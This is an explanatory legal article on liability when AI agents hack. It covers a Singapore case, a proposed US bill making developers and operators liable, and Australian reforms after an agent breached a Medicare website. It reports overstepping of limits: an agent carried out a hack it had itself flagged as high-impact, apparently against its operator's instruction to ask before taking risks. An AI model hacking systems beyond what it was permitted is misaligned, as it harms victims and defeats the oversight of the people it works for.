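Criminal law is hard to apply to an agent's hacking because most hacking offences require a person to have acted knowingly or intentionally. In the Singapore case, the agent described the hack in its reasoning as a high-impact action, but that doesn't mean Alice or anyone at Company Y knew about it. A Singapore court faced a related problem in *Quoine v B2C2*, where a glitch led trading programs to exchange cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. To decide who knew of the mistake, the majority looked at the programmer's state of mind when writing the program. This approach works less well for an AI agent, which can do things its makers never considered.

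Prosecutors and victims are already testing existing laws. Dickinson Wright describes a lawsuit in which the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer access law. OpenAI is contesting it. Florida's attorney general has also sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and wants a court to stop the company from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party.

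US Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that they had introduced the bill. It was still a proposal when Dickinson Wright wrote about it on 9 November.

MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes separate rules for developers and operators. Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. Liability would not require proof that the developer intended a particular hack. But a developer with reasonable safeguards would not be liable, so victims could still go uncompensated, as they can under negligence law.

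The rule for operators covers those who knowingly run an agent that "recklessly causes" hacking damage. For people like Alice, liability may depend on whether "recklessly" describes the software's behaviour or the operator's. She knowingly ran the agent, so on the first reading she might be liable for a hack she had tried to prevent, assuming that an ordinary user counts as an operator. On the second, she probably isn't liable, because she told the agent to ask before taking risks. Hawley's own account supports the second reading. In MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, he says the bill would make users liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way". That would cover someone who had read about an earlier break-in and told the agent to do whatever it takes.

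Australia is considering a similar rule for developers. In November 2026, its government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the Medicare incident. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, one suggestion was a new offence for a company whose model engages in harmful conduct that the company failed to take reasonable steps to prevent. The government has agreed only to consider changing the criminal law.

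Australia also plans to make AI companies report breaches. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, a Reuters report, says the legislation is due in 2027. It also says OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic told parliament they would welcome such a duty, and both acknowledged that they currently decide whether to notify anyone. A duty to report would have given the people responsible for the Medicare website a chance to respond before September, though it wouldn't have kept the agent out.
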